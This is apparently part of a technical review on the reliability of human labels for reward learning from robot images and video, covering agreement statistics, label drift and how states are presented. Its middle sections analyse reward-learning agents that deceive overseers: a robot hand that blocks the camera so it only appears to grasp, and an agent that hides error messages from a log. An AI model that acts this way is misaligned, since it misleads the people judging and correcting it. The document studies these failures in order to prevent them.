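The test begins with hidden repeats, which are states that an operator has already judged and sees again without warning. If the repeat comes later in the same session, a changed answer is usually a random slip. If it comes in another session, the operator's standards or the conditions may also have changed. Suppose an operator repeats 85% of their labels within a session but only 75% between sessions. The extra 10 points of change probably come from something that differs between sessions. With 200 repeats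 of each kind, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors and unlikely to be chance, but with 50 of each, a gap of the same size could easily be chance.

If an operator remembers their earlier answer, their judgements will look more stable than they are. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends leaving at least 20 other items between a label and its repeat. That may be too few for images, since people could easily remember a picture of a robot lying on its back.

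Having annotators label some items twice, to test whether their judgements are stable, can cost little. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items. In their example, five people give 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, and repeating 5% adds 500 labels, which raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250. For datasets that many people will use, they recommend repeating 20 to 30% of the items after one or two weeks, as part of a programme that raises the cost by at least half.

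They also say that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one person's consistency reliably, which seems optimistic. If an operator gives the same label on 15 of 20 repeats, the 95% confidence interval for their consistency runs from about 56% to 94%. With 100 repeats and the same rate of agreement, it runs from 67% to 83%. FRESH used only 500 labels for Bowling, so repeating 5% of them would give 25 repeats. A project of that size should repeat a larger share.

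Repeated judgements by the same operator don't show whether that operator is harsher than others, so several operators need to judge some of the same states. Having five operators judge the same 200 states, instead of one, adds 800 labels. Doing this for every item is expensive. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge computer-using agents, three annotators judged each recording independently and experienced reviewers settled the disagreements, which took about 800 hours including a second check of the hardest cases. A random subset is enough to measure agreement. When the budget forces a choice between more states and more operators per state, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) favours more responses per item as an efficient way to reach statistically significant results, although its evidence comes from ratings of text.

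Labelling states in random order breaks the link between state and condition. It also makes drift visible, because the share of "good" labels should stay roughly level from the first day to the last if judgements are stable. Random order requires no extra labels, but the project has to give up sorted queues. An improving agent also reaches some states only late in training, so nobody can judge those early. Keeping a fixed set of early states and mixing them into every later session partly solves this problem.

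*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, used random order and 80 hidden repeats for each of two annotators. The annotators gave the same label again on 61 and 67 of the repeats (76% and 84%). One annotator labelled 5.6% of a group of recent items "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Because the order was random, the shift raised the rate for all kinds of item alike, so comparisons between kinds remained fairly safe.

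The hidden repeats did not detect this shift. Only two of that annotator's repeats changed into or out of "annoying", both into it. The paper applied McNemar's test, which ignores unchanged labels and tests whether changes in one direction are more frequent than chance would explain. With two changes, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six changes, and six are enough only if all are in the same direction. If a label is rare, a few dozen repeats will seldom provide that many.

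The record for each label should include a code for the operator, the date and time, and the label's position in the session. Logging these details takes almost no effort during collection, but nobody can reconstruct them afterwards. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* notes that public benchmarks often omit persistent rater identifiers. Without them, an outsider cannot calculate a rater's test-retest agreement.

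### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose an operator labels 100 states on two occasions:

| | Good the second time | Bad the second time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good the first time | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Bad the first time | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The operator repeated 75 labels, so the raw agreement is 0.75. But someone who ignored the images and said "good" 55% of the time at first and 50% of the time later would also have repeated many labels:

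$$P_e = 0.55\times0.50 + 0.45\times0.50 = 0.50$$

Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over it:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1-P_e} = \frac{0.75-0.50}{1-0.50} = 0.50$$

where $P_o$ is the raw agreement. The operator achieved half of the possible improvement on chance. With 100 states, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.33 to 0.67. The operator changed 15 labels from good to bad and 10 from bad to good, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.42, so there is no real sign that they became harsher.

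Kappa falls when one label is rare. In FRESH, about one label in six was "good". If an operator uses that proportion on both occasions, chance agreement is $(1/6)^2+(5/6)^2 = 0.72$. A raw agreement of 80% then gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80-0.72}{1-0.72} \approx 0.28$$

Of 300 states, this operator labels 50 "good" on each occasion, but only 20 get that label both times. The 80% agreement comes mostly from the 220 states labelled "bad" both times. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of texts and another accepted 199. Their raw agreement was 99.5% and their kappa was 0.

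Many researchers regard such results as a defect, "the kappa paradox", and use Gwet's AC1 instead. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but its chance term for two labels is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of "good" labels. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this term cannot exceed 0.5. For the 100 states above, AC1 is 0.50, the same as kappa. When one label in six is "good", AC1 is 0.72.

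Of the "good" labels, 60% did not recur, even though the AC1 of 0.72 looks reassuring. Kappa's lower value is more useful for spotting this problem in a system like FRESH, which gives a bonus for good states. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that chance agreement always depends on a model of how people would label without real agreement, so switching to AC1 changes what the coefficient measures. The best solution is to publish the four counts with any coefficient so that readers can see how often each label recurred.

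*GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used AC1 to measure agreement on judgements similar to those in this field. Five annotators looked at screenshots from apps and websites and decided whether each one matched a described state. Across 71 states, raw agreement was 83.1% and AC1 was 0.848. The two figures were probably calculated from different labels, because AC1 cannot be higher than raw agreement on the same labels. Zhang and colleagues calculated AC1 from one yes-or-no label per state, which combined the answers for up to five screenshots. The annotators were checking states against written descriptions, so their agreement is weak evidence of how far they would agree on which states are good.

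Comparisons avoid the problem of rare labels because either item can come first, so both answers are about equally common. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is 0.428.

That calculation used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two people. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, notes that this measure requires the same number of labels for every item, whereas Krippendorff's alpha allows missing labels. For ratings, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from real differences between items. A method with a fixed threshold needs the version that counts an operator's overall harshness as error, while a method that uses only the order of states can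 use a version that ignores it. An ordinary correlation always ignores harshness, so two operators' ratings can correlate perfectly even if one operator always rates a point lower.

Researchers often call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch proposed these labels and, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn against comparing kappa between studies, because it depends heavily on how common each label is. They recommend reporting at least two measures.

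### Sensitivity and criterion

Agreement can fall because an operator has become worse at telling good states from bad ones, or because the operator tells them apart as well as ever but says "good" more readily. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates these two causes. *Beyond detection rate* describes its simplest form, in which each item gives the observer some amount of evidence and the observer says "yes" if the evidence exceeds a criterion.

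The method needs some states with known answers. For example, sensors may have recorded whether the robot broke the glass. The hit rate $H$ is the share of good states that the operator calls good, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of bad states that the operator calls good. Then

$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.50)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. Sensitivity is $d'$, and a higher value means better discrimination. The criterion is $c$, and a lower value means a more lenient operator.

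Suppose an operator starts the project with $H=0.84$ and $F=0.16$, which gives a sensitivity of 1.99 and a criterion of 0. A month later the rates are 0.93 and 0.31. Sensitivity is almost unchanged at 1.97, but the criterion has fallen to −0.49, so the operator is about as able as before but more lenient.

Accuracy alone would be misleading here. If one state in six is good, the operator's accuracy falls from 84% to 73%, which could be mistaken for a loss of skill. The share of "good" labels that are correct falls from 51% to about 38%.

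$H$ and $F$ are the $t$ and $f$ in the earlier formula $g' = f+(t-f)g$, so we can use it to calculate how the shift affects a learned reward function. The difference $t-f$ only falls from 0.68 to 0.62, and states keep their order, but the true probability a state needs to cross FRESH's threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.31. A project can correct this by adjusting the threshold or by asking for comparisons. Neither method can recover lost sensitivity, because the labels themselves contain less information.

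*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that observers adjust their criterion to the consequences of each kind of mistake. A supervisor who complains only about missed good states may therefore make operators more lenient without improving their judgement. Rates of 0 or 1 are common with small samples and make $z$ infinite, so *Mistaking imagination for reality* adds 0.5 to the relevant count in such cases.

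If a judgement is a matter of taste, there are no known answers, so the project can't count hits or false alarms. It can still track how often an operator says "good" about the same fixed set of states.

### Splitting the variation by source

With several operators, repeated states and a good log, one model can estimate all the sources of variation together. Let $y_{ijk}$ be the rating that operator $j$ gives state $i$ on occasion $k$:

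$$y_{ijk} = \mu + s_i + o_j + (so)_{ij} + t_{jk} + e_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $s_i$ is how good the state is, and $o_j$ is the operator's general leniency. The term $(so)_{ij}$ is the operator's particular opinion of that state, $t_{jk}$ is the operator's extra leniency on that occasion, and $e_{ijk}$ is everything else. A mixed-effects model treats these terms as random draws and estimates how much each one varies. It can also include fixed effects, such as a steady trend over the weeks.

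Suppose the model attributes 50% of the variance to states, 10% to operators' leniency, 15% to their opinions of particular states, 5% to occasions and 20% to the rest. (These figures are only an illustration.) A single rating then has a reliability of 0.50. If one operator rates each state on three occasions, averaging reduces only the last two kinds of error:

$$\frac{0.50}{0.50+0.10+0.15+(0.05+0.20)/3} = 0.60$$

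Three different operators rating each state once would reduce all four kinds:

$$\frac{0.50}{0.50+(0.10+0.15+0.05+0.20)/3} = 0.75$$

Both plans require three ratings per state, but the second is clearly better. If occasions had caused most of the variation, its advantage would have been much smaller.

This approach comes from educational testing, where it is called generalizability theory. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) describes how the method splits the variance of scores into parts and then projects how dependable other designs would be. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), human raters differed noticeably in strictness, and the projected reliability with two raters and two writing tasks was 0.81.

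The model can separate two sources of variation in the judgements only if the study design varies them separately. If each operator works on a single day, the model can't distinguish an operator's general leniency from their mood that day. If no operator judges the same state twice, it can't distinguish an operator's settled opinion of a state from a slip.

For good-or-bad labels, the same terms predict the log-odds of "good" instead of a rating. *Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets* (2023) used a similar model for the mistakes people made when labelling aerial and satellite images. Mistakes were more common in some categories than in others, and certain images had unusually many, so labels were not flipped at a uniform rate. When the correct answers are known, a project can also fit separate models to sensitivity and criterion, as *The differential effect of chronological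 age and brain age on cognitive fatigue* did for blocks of work within sessions.

### Looking for instability in existing data

Ghafouri and colleagues searched for unstable judgements in two published datasets that language-model researchers use. PRISM contains people's ratings of language models' replies. PluriHarms contains 100 annotators' ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various requests are. Neither dataset had a planned retest, so the researchers used software to find pairs of very similar texts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of a person's score shifts.

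By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The result depends heavily on the rule. In a broader set of PRISM pairs, 54% were inconsistent under the 15-point rule, but 21% were when a difference had to exceed two of the annotator's own standard deviations.

The PluriHarms figure also counts some legitimate differences as inconsistencies. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs one request was more harmful by the paper's criteria. Of the 240 "inconsistent" observations, 106 were differences in the direction expected from the definitions in the paper's appendix. The three pairs with equivalent requests are better evidence, and in 16.7% of their observations the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated the harm of a request to override a reactor's safety controls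 at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

The paper also reports that the median annotator's inconsistency rate is 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The median can differ from the pooled rate because it gives each annotator equal weight, regardless of how many pairs they have. Suppose one annotator has 9 inconsistent pairs out of 90, and two others each have 3 out of 5. The pooled rate is 15%, but the median is 60%.

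In PRISM, the gap between the median of 56.4% and the rate of 19.9% probably has another cause. The appendix applies the same similarity cut-off to a pool of 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent, and the median seems to come from that pool rather than from the 683 pairs. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't justify concluding that most people are inconsistent and a few consistent people lower the overall rate.

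### Four kinds of response

In 44 cases in PRISM, the same person rated an identical reply to an identical prompt from the same model more than once. The ratings were 35 points apart on average. One annotator gave a simple greeting 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions.

However, the researchers drew these 44 cases only from pairs of identical replies whose ratings were at least 15 points apart. The cases illustrate large inconsistencies but cannot be used to estimate how common they are. The filter also did not require the earlier conversations to match, and a reply such as "You're welcome" may deserve different ratings after good advice and bad advice. Some pairs may therefore have been the same observation in different states.

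Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four types. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, answers from people with no real preference, such as the ratings of the greeting. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. For instance, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four were measurement artefacts, such as a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the prompt. One was a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

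The paper recommends excluding or down-weighting non-attitudes, asking better questions where preferences are constructed, repairing the task where there are artefacts, and training on genuine preferences. An image of an environment with nothing important in it might produce non-attitudes, and an "unsure" button would help. But sorting the cases into these types required interpretation. The paper points out that all 18 cases with generic content were non-attitudes, but content type was one of the classification criteria, so this is weak support for the categories.

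### Whether the inconsistency matters

To measure the consequences, Ghafouri and colleagues defined inconsistency differently. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. Annotators with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the others. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

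That is a large effect, but it doesn't prove that the remaining annotators were right. Requests within a theme can differ in severity, so someone who carefully distinguishes mild requests from serious ones will also give varied ratings and may count as inconsistent. In a simulation with five annotators per request, using only the more consistent people flipped 17 majority labels compared with using everyone, while using only the less consistent people flipped 11. The choice of annotators clearly matters, but these figures don't show which group a project should prefer. Themes accounted for about half of the variance in the inconsistency measure and annotators for only about a ninth, which is a reason to examine difficult topics before removing people.

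Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection that a richer statistical model could account for the inconsistency. They reply that no single noise model fits both answers that reflect no preference and answers that depend on wording. This is convincing only when the data don't include the conditions under which people answered, since a model can include anything the project recorded.

Another objection is that errors average out over many labels. They reply that systematic errors don't, as in the earlier fatigue example. They answer the complaint about cost by arguing that even a small set of repeats is informative. They also reject inattention as the whole explanation, because the inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, and it varied with wording and content. Some of their own cases, such as the high score for a repeated prompt, do look like inattention.

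They also consider whether human feedback will matter less as models learn from automatically checked answers, and respond that it remains central to safety training. The last objection is that the problem may be rare or harmless in practice, and they concede that this is an open question. They did not test whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

### A retest after three days

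*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a planned retest, so it avoids the selection problem of the 44 cases. Participants compared two answers to a question they had asked, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Same side after three days | Rate |
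|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Strong preferences were more stable, as one would expect, but with groups of only 29 and 46, the 15-point difference could be due to chance.

People with perfectly stable preferences could have produced all the rates in the table through ordinary random variation in their answers. If a person chooses one side with a fixed probability $p$ each time, two answers will match with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is 59% for a $p$ of 0.71 and 74% for a $p$ of 0.85. Repeats within the first session would have helped to separate this explanation from a real change of mind, but the study reports none.

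Slight preferences were not very consistent, so the researchers kept only the 291 "much better" pairs for their reward model. This gives cleaner labels but removes the close decisions, so a robot would learn little from the remaining pairs about choosing between two nearly equal grasps.

### Agreement on the wrong answer, or on different questions

Operators can all agree and still be wrong. For example, they would all judge the cracked mug to be undamaged if the camera showed only its intact side. The mistake can show up only in information from outside the image, such as a second camera's view, a sensor reading or the outcome of the task.

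Two operators can also each have excellent test-retest agreement while interpreting the question differently. Asked whether a state is good, one may judge how tidy the table looks now, and another may judge how likely the robot is to finish clearing it. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, and they acknowledge that consistency checks cannot detect this difference.

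In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. The intraclass correlation was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variance in their ratings came from differences between the responses. The experts held different views about what an AI system should do for someone in distress, so more careful labelling would not have resolved their disagreement.

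One way to find such differences is to take operators who agree on most states and look for kinds of state on which they consistently disagree. Asking the operators to explain their judgements is often quicker. The annotators for *OSReward* had to write down their reasoning with every verdict, and even a few dozen such notes would show that one operator was judging the state of the table and the other was judging the robot's chances of success.

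## Presenting image-based states so that people can judge them

Operators can disagree, or agree on a mistake, because of the image they are shown. Someone judging whether a robot has picked up a cup may be looking at a small, flat image that doesn't show the answer. They then have to guess, and the guess is recorded in the dataset as a judgement of the state.

### What an image leaves out

A single frame doesn't show how fast things are moving or in which direction. A pole leaning slightly left on a moving cart may be falling or swinging back upright. A frame also gives only weak clues to depth, and it often doesn't show whether two objects are touching, because a gripper that touches a cup and one that stops a millimetre short can differ by less than a pixel. Some objects are hidden behind others. Nor does a frame show what happened earlier, so a cleared table looks the same whether the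 robot put the plates in the cupboard or in the bin.

The agent often has information the operator lacks. In a simulator, it usually receives speeds and joint angles as exact numbers, while the operator watches a video. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) had volunteers choose between videos of simulated robots, and a language model used the choices to write better reward functions. The researchers left out one task, in which a robot dog had to follow random commands, because people could hardly tell from the video whether it had obeyed.

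Such cases are common in real footage too. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), one person watched 200 robot videos from public datasets and tried to label each attempt a success or a failure. The outcome was unclear in 65 of them, almost a third, though another labeller might have found fewer unclear cases.

A poor label can have three causes: the image lacks the information, the information is there but hard to see, or nobody has settled how good a state must be to count as "good". Suppose operators disagree about whether a gripper is holding a cup. If the cup hides the fingers, the image lacks the information and looking more carefully won't help. If a four-pixel gap separates the finger from the cup, operators will see it once they enlarge the image. And if everyone can see that the cup is dangling from one finger by its handle, they disagree about what "holding" means.

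A small test can distinguish these causes. If labels change when operators also see a second camera's view, the first image lacked information they needed. If labels change when operators see the same image enlarged or the same clip slowed down, they had trouble perceiving what was already there. If operators describe the scene in the same words but still label it differently, they need a written rule for borderline cases.

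Agreement statistics are less helpful. Poor visibility lowers an operator's sensitivity, and an unsettled threshold leads operators to use different criteria. Repeated judgements and states judged by several operators can reveal both problems. But missing information may not affect the statistics at all, as in the earlier example of the cracked mug.

### A hand between the camera and the object

The best-known example is in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. People compared clips of its behaviour, as in the method of Christiano and colleagues. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to grasp it.

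To see why training would favour this, suppose that a real grasp is worth 1 and an empty hand 0, and that both produce the same picture. An operator who sees the picture thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the hand is holding the object, and so values the picture at 0.8. A reward function fitted to these values therefore gives 0.8 to both the real grasp and the empty hand.

The easier behaviour now has the higher expected learned reward. If the agent attempts a real grasp, succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise visibly fails, its expected learned reward is $0.6\times0.8=0.48$. If it can put its hand in front of the camera 95% of the time, its expected learned reward for doing so is $0.95\times0.8=0.76$, although the true value of that behaviour is zero.

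Every operator might label the picture "good" throughout the project, so the labels could be perfectly stable and still wrong. If an operator finds out about the illusion halfway through, they may start to label the picture "bad". A retest would record this as instability, although the operator is now better informed. But the new labels aren't much better, because the operator also labels real grasps that produce the same picture "bad", which lowers the reward for both states without separating them.

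The solution has to change the image itself. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, and says this addressed the problem. It did not report how much the lines reduced operators' errors. As an illustration, if they raised the operator's belief to 0.95 for a real grasp and lowered it to 0.10 for an empty hand, the expected rewards would be 0.57 for attempting a grasp and about 0.10 for blocking the view.

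### An operator who sees part of the state

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the general theory. Let $\vec{s}$ be a sequence of states and $G(\vec{s})$ its return, the discounted sum of its rewards. The operator sees only the observations $\vec{o}$ and has a belief $B(\vec{s}\mid\vec{o})$, the probability they give to each sequence that might lie behind them. To this operator, the observations are worth

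$$(BG)(\vec{o}) = \sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s}\mid\vec{o})\,G(\vec{s})$$

and the operator compares two clips by the Bradley–Terry formula, with these expected returns in place of the true ones. The model has a single operator with fixed values and no moods. Apart from random variation in the answers, the operator is perfectly stable.

Standard training treats the answers as if the operator had seen the states. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and exactly one observation for each state, it learns how good each sequence looks, $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant. The gap between $G_{\text{obs}}$ and $G$ can go either way:

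$$E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}-G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\ G-G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^+$ is the amount by which the operator overestimates a sequence, and $E^-$ the amount by which they underestimate it.

A policy shows "deceptive inflation" relative to a reference policy if it looks better and raises the average overestimation. It shows "overjustification" if it lowers the average underestimation but is truly worse, for example because it spends effort on looking good. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures when compared with a truly optimal policy that doesn't look best. The theorem does not give the size of the loss.

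One of their examples is an agent that installs software while the operator reads a log. The agent can install with errors shown in the log, install with error messages switched off, or skip the installation. The log is empty both when an installation fails with its errors hidden and when the agent skips it. For illustration, suppose a success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and skipping 0.

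In the first setting below, the installation works half the time, and an operator who sees a silent log thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely. In the second, it works 10% of the time, and the operator thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely.

| The agent's choice | True return, first setting | Apparent return, first setting | True return, second setting | Apparent return, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
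| Install normally | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| Install with errors hidden | 0 | 1.5 | −4.8 | −4.3 |
| Skip | 0 | −3.0 | 0 | −5.4 |

The trusting operator teaches the agent to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. The suspicious operator teaches it overjustification: the agent attempts an installation that will almost certainly fail, because skipping it looks like a cover-up. Lang and colleagues found the same two outcomes when they simulated standard training with a trusting and a suspicious operator. A robot arm might similarly waste time holding each object up to the camera, only because operators assume it has failed when they can't see its fingers.

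A training method that models the operator's beliefs can correct for some of this. In four simulated cases where standard training failed, such a method found the best policy in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. They also prove that small errors in the model of the operator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided that the feedback contains enough information to determine the returns.

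Sometimes it doesn't. In the grasping example, suppose that comparisons with other scenes fix the value of the ambiguous picture at 0.8. If $r_g$ and $r_e$ are the rewards for a grasp and an empty hand, the method knows only that

$$0.8\,r_g + 0.2\,r_e = 0.8$$

The intended rewards, 1 and 0, satisfy this equation, but so do 0 and 4, which would give the empty hand the highest reward. No number of labels for the same picture can show which pair is correct, but labels for a picture that clearly shows the empty hand can.

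### Single images and whole sequences

Operators may also judge the same material differently when its format changes. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, asked 33 people to rate a simulated system that was supposed to mark everyone near a railway line. The marks were drawn in advance. Participants rated the system's performance from 0 to 100 on each of ten images, then watched the ten again and rated the whole sequence.

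| What the system did | Average rating of the single images | Rating of the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Marked everyone | 95.4 | 95.0 |
| Missed people who were hard to see | 74.5 | 66.2 |
| Missed people in plain sight | 69.0 | 53.9 |

When the system made mistakes, people judged the sequence more harshly than the individual images in it. The length of a mistake hardly mattered once it affected more than two images. Sequences with three affected images scored 55.5 on average, and those with all ten affected scored 57.8. No averaging rule would produce this, because even if people had given 0 to the three affected images and 95 to the other seven, the average would have been 66.5.

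This conflicts with the usual formula in reward learning, which values a clip by adding up the rewards of its frames. If operators judge a robot's clips as these participants judged the train sequences, one bad moment counts for more in a label on the clip than in labels on the frames. When a project switches from frames to clips, its share of "good" labels might then fall even though neither the agent nor the operators have changed. The record for each label should therefore include the format, along with the operator and the time.

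Müller's participants judged a detector rather than the state of an environment. They also always rated the images before the sequence, so some of the extra harshness may have come from seeing the mistakes a second time.

The experiment also gives a clear example of an unsettled threshold. An instruction video told participants that the system's only job was to detect people and that it could not assess danger, but they still took danger into account. When the system missed hard-to-see people less than 40 metres from the train, the average rating was 36.3 if those people were in the train's path and 68.6 if they were outside it. Operators labelling a robot's grasp may likewise mark it down because a child is standing nearby, even if instructed not to.

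### How well people agree about what a video shows

In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026), three annotators answered five yes-or-no questions about 180 computer-generated videos. In each video, something was supposed to happen while the view was blocked, such as a cup filling with water behind a piece of cardboard. The second column of the table shows how often two annotators gave the same answer. The third gives the average of one annotator's accuracy on the cases the other marked "yes" and on those the other marked "no", so guessing scores 50%.

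| Question | Same answer | Balanced agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Did the requested action happen? | 88.5% | 78.2% |
| Was the view fully blocked? | 65.9% | 66.8% |
| Did the process continue while hidden? | 74.7% | 62.3% |
| Was the change physically plausible? | 72.2% | 64.5% |
| Did the scene stay consistent? | 91.1% | 62.9% |

The 91.1% agreement on consistency is high largely because one answer was much more common than the other. After balancing for this, people agreed no more on consistency than on most other questions. Ma and colleagues attribute the low agreement on physics and blocked views to annotators applying different thresholds, such as how completely a view had to be blocked to count. Generated videos contain oddities that real cameras never record, so agreement on real footage could well be higher.

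Longer clips seem harder to judge. In *RoboGaze* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate robot videos, two annotators independently looked for failures in each of 914 clips. Kappa for whether a clip contained a failure was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for those over 80 seconds. Agreement on the severity of failures fell from 0.61 to 0.46. But long clips may also show more complicated tasks, and kappa depends on how common failures are, so length may not be the only cause.

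### A runner that looked slower than it was

Yu and colleagues describe a volunteer who watched videos of six simulated humanoid robots and had to pick the one that ran fastest. The simulator's scores, which the volunteer couldn't see, were 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94. The volunteer correctly ruled out the two robots that mostly spun on the spot and the two slower runners, but then mistakenly chose the one that scored 4.52 over the one that scored 5.94.

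The volunteer had judged speed by how soon a robot left the picture, and the two robots were running in slightly different directions. A robot running at 30 degrees to the straight line across the picture travels about 15% farther before it reaches the edge, so it has to be about 15% faster to leave at the same moment. Anyone who used this rule would make the same error each time they saw the video.

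The early error did limited damage here, since the robots still improved. The volunteer's choices in the five rounds scored 4.52, 6.07, 6.81, 6.36 and 6.98. Across the volunteers' trials, the final score on this task was 8.39, compared with 9.23 when a program picked the best robot by its true score. On a task in which a robot hand turns an object, the corresponding scores were 10.7 and 13.2. These gaps don't show the effect of human misjudgement alone, because the trials with people also used a different language model and a stricter rule for choosing the final result.

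### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Showing several moments instead of one has the best evidence, though that evidence comes from a program's judgements rather than people's. Chen's RoboJev is a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about images and text, and it estimates the probability that a robot completed its task. On robots and laboratories that were new to it, RoboJev gave a success a higher probability than a failure 89% of the time when given ten frames, and 78% of the time when given only the last frame from each camera. The model on which Chen built RoboJev scored 88% with four frames and 90% with ten, under slightly different instructions. A handful of frames spread over the attempt may be enough to judge the outcome, but they can still miss a brief spill or collision.

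Slower replay makes fast events easier to see but cannot show anything the camera did not record. Xiao and colleagues used slowed playback for FRESH but did not measure its effect. Slower replay could also mislead operators judging whether a robot arm is moving dangerously fast, so they should see the clip at normal speed as well.

A second camera can show what the first one misses. A side view would have made the gap between the robot hand and the object obvious. RoboJev can use final images from extra cameras, but Chen did not test how much they help, and none of the human-judgement studies above measured this either. The case for extra views rests on geometry and is convincing when objects are hidden, but extra views do not help when the threshold is unsettled.

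Extra views for every label are expensive. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing judgements based on full observations with cheaper ones based on partial observations, and a project can use the same idea to audit its labels. Suppose operators label 200 random states from the usual image, and later label them again with a second view and the sensor readings. If 30 labels change, the rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 20%. Some of these changes will be ordinary inconsistency, so operators should also judge another 200 states twice from the same image for comparison.

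Cues such as the depth lines take little work to add. In Yu and colleagues' hand task, the video showed the target position next to the object, and a new target appeared whenever the hand reached the old one. Volunteers could hardly measure the remaining angle by eye, but they could notice how often the target changed. Grid lines on the floor would probably have helped operators judge the runners' speed. A speedometer would have shown the speed directly, but a project doesn't need operators to judge something it can already measure exactly.

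Any remedy that gives operators more information must also give that information to the learned reward function. If operators see the depth lines but the network gets only the plain image, its inputs for real and false grasps are still identical. The network will give both the average of their labels, however accurate those labels are.

A "cannot tell" button, like the "not sure" option in FRESH, keeps guesses out of the data. If two operators agree on all 135 of the clear videos in Chen's set and guess at random on the other 65, they will agree on about 84% of the 200, and the disagreements will look like carelessness. If both always call unclear attempts failures, they will agree on 100%, which is worse because the problem can't be seen in the labels. It also helps to ask why an operator cannot tell, since different causes need different repairs. *OPIS* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026),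 a benchmark for generated video, has separate labels for objects that are hidden, out of view or too small.

The button does not prevent the grasp illusion, because those operators thought they could judge what they saw. If the project simply drops skipped states, the reward function's values for them will be based only on similar-looking states, and an agent may learn to stay where nobody can judge it.

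Showing several states together gives operators a common reference point. In Yu and colleagues' study, volunteers watched six videos per round and picked the best and the worst. These choices were enough to guide training, with effort equivalent to 49 comparisons. Yu and colleagues didn't compare this format with ordinary pairs. The misjudged runner was also shown among six videos, so showing several videos from the same poor angle doesn't correct a misleading view.

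Labelling aids such as checklists and worked examples help most when a threshold is unsettled. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that splitting a judgement into narrow questions is not enough by itself, because people still gave different answers a third of the time even to a question as narrow as "Was the view fully blocked?" A rule such as "hidden completely for at least two seconds" would leave less to the annotator's judgement. Müller's experiment is a reason to check that operators follow such a rule, for example by asking them to explain some of their labels briefly.

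### Vision-language models as judges

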